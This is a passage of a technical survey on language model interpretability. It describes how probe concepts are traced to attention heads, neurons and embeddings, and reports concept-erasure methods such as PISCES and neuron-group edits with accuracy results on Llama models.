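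They tested several components on artificial prompts. They call these tests probes, though they are not trained linear classifiers. One prompt repeats a sequence of 60 random tokens, and a component scores highly if it responds much more to the second copy than to the first. Another repeats the tokens in a different order. The layer-3 component ranked first in that test among components that devote at least a quarter of their read direction, by squared length, to the same head. It ranked second in a similar test with names. Because these prompts differ from the original sentence, the tests are a useful check on labels that came from reading examples.

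The trace is incomplete because it can't explain how the model would choose between two women's names. ASPD found no component specific to "Mary", and the final steps promote female names and suppress male ones.

### Erasing concepts from weights

Concept erasure is a more practical test of the link between features and weights. Researchers choose a concept, such as Harry Potter, edit the weights that seem to write it, and check whether the model can still answer questions about it.

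In *Precise In-Parameter Concept Erasure in Large Language Models*, Gur-Arieh, Suslik and colleagues (2025) apply a sparse autoencoder to the weights themselves. An MLP's output is a weighted sum of its value vectors, so an autoencoder trained on MLP outputs can also split a value vector into features. Their method, PISCES, works in four steps:

1. Find features whose top vocabulary tokens relate to the concept.
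2. Find the value vectors that contain those features most strongly.
3. Replace the features' activations in those vectors with negative values.
4. Decode the result and put it back into the model as the new value vector.

Across 11 concepts, this left Llama-3.1-8B with 7.7% of its original accuracy on questions about the concept and 87.6% on similar topics. Fine-tuning on related text that didn't contain the answers brought accuracy on the concept back to 65% of the original, compared with at least 93% for four other methods. This recovery suggests that much of the knowledge survived the edit, although the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) contrasts PISCES with methods that mainly suppress unwanted outputs.

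Another approach builds the features from neurons, so that the link to weights is there from the start. Shafran, Geiger and Geva (2025), in *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups*, record neuron activations on many tokens in a matrix A and factorise it:

A ≈ ZY

Each column z of Z describes a small group of neurons that tend to fire together, and Y, which has no negative entries, gives each group's strength at each token. The write direction of a group is the weighted sum of its value vectors:

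f = z₁v₁ + z₂v₂ + …

For example, a group with weights 2 and 1 and value vectors (1, 0) and (−1, 1) writes along (1, 1). The second value vector is perpendicular to (1, 1), so a search by cosine similarity to a probe in that direction would miss it. In tests on Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and GPT-2, these groups steered text towards a concept better than sparse autoencoder features or mean differences did.

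Suslik, Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Don't Forget Your Embeddings*, use such groups for erasure. They add up the neurons' read directions in the same way, so each group has both a read direction and a write direction. They then remove the read direction from the neurons' input weights and the write direction from their output weights. Editing only the input weights usually erased more than editing only the output weights, which suggests that stopping neurons from firing on a concept can matter more than changing what they write.

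They also edited token embeddings, which are the first term in the residual stream's sum. The table shows Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's accuracy on multiple-choice questions, averaged over 18 concepts. Random guessing would score 25%.

| Edit | Erased concept | Similar topics |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.4% | 92.4% |
| MLP neuron groups | 43.8% | 75.1% |
| Embeddings | 45.8% | 85.4% |
| Both | 29.1% | 76.4% |
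| Random noise in the same embeddings | 76.9% | 90.6% |

Editing the embeddings of at most 174 tokens per concept did almost as much as editing the MLPs in every layer, so a trace limited to MLP weights could miss a large part of a concept's source. Noise scaled to the size of the edits had only a small effect, which shows that the direction of the edits matters. After the combined edit, fine-tuning on related text raised accuracy to only 35%, compared with 70% to 76% for two earlier methods.

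These experiments show that researchers can use features to find weights that affect behaviour. But they measure what a model can output about a subject, which may depend on different weights than a probe's score does. The drop on similar topics also shows that the edits affect more than the chosen concept.

### Do the features cover the probe's concept?

An autoencoder trained without labels learns features that help it rebuild activations, and these may not include the concept that a probe detects. Suppose the first coordinate of the stream has a variance of 1 and is unrelated to the concept, while the second is 0.1 when the concept is present and −0.1 when it is absent. An autoencoder that ignores the second coordinate still captures 99% of the variance. The probe (0, 1) separates the original activations perfectly, but it gives every rebuilt activation a score of 0.

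Probes are particularly prone to this problem because a filter favours directions in which activations vary little within each class, while the reconstruction loss rewards capturing directions in which they vary a lot.

In the transcoder traces by Palit and colleagues, the features recover a probe's direction more fully for some concepts than for others. They recover the sentiment probe's direction only partly, unlike the toxicity probe's. One sentiment feature responds to superlatives even when they are part of a name. For truthfulness, an important feature fires on place names, which can appear in both true and false statements. In Llama-3.2-1B, ablating the features specific to the truthfulness probe left its average score at 0.11, and ablating those it shared with the next-token prediction lowered the score only to 0.08.

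Erasure has the same limitation. Gur-Arieh and colleagues found that PISCES worked best for concepts with clear, specific features, such as golf and baseball, and less well for uranium, which lacked them. Across concepts, the better the features matched the concept, the less accuracy tended to remain after erasure (correlation −0.72).

How researchers label features also affects which ones they find. In Llama, Suslik and colleagues found an average of 90 neuron groups per concept when they labeled groups by the tokens that activate them, but only 11 when they used the vocabulary tokens that each group's write direction promotes. A group can activate on a concept without writing it, so the first method may include many groups that don't write the concept. The second may miss groups that write it in a form that vocabulary tokens don't reveal.

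Before tracing features to weights, a researcher can measure coverage by running the probe separately on the rebuilt activations and on the errors ε. If the probe still separates the two classes on the rebuilt activations, the features carry enough of the concept to be worth tracing. If the probe works only on the errors, direct attribution to heads and neurons is the better choice, because it uses the probe direction rather than features.
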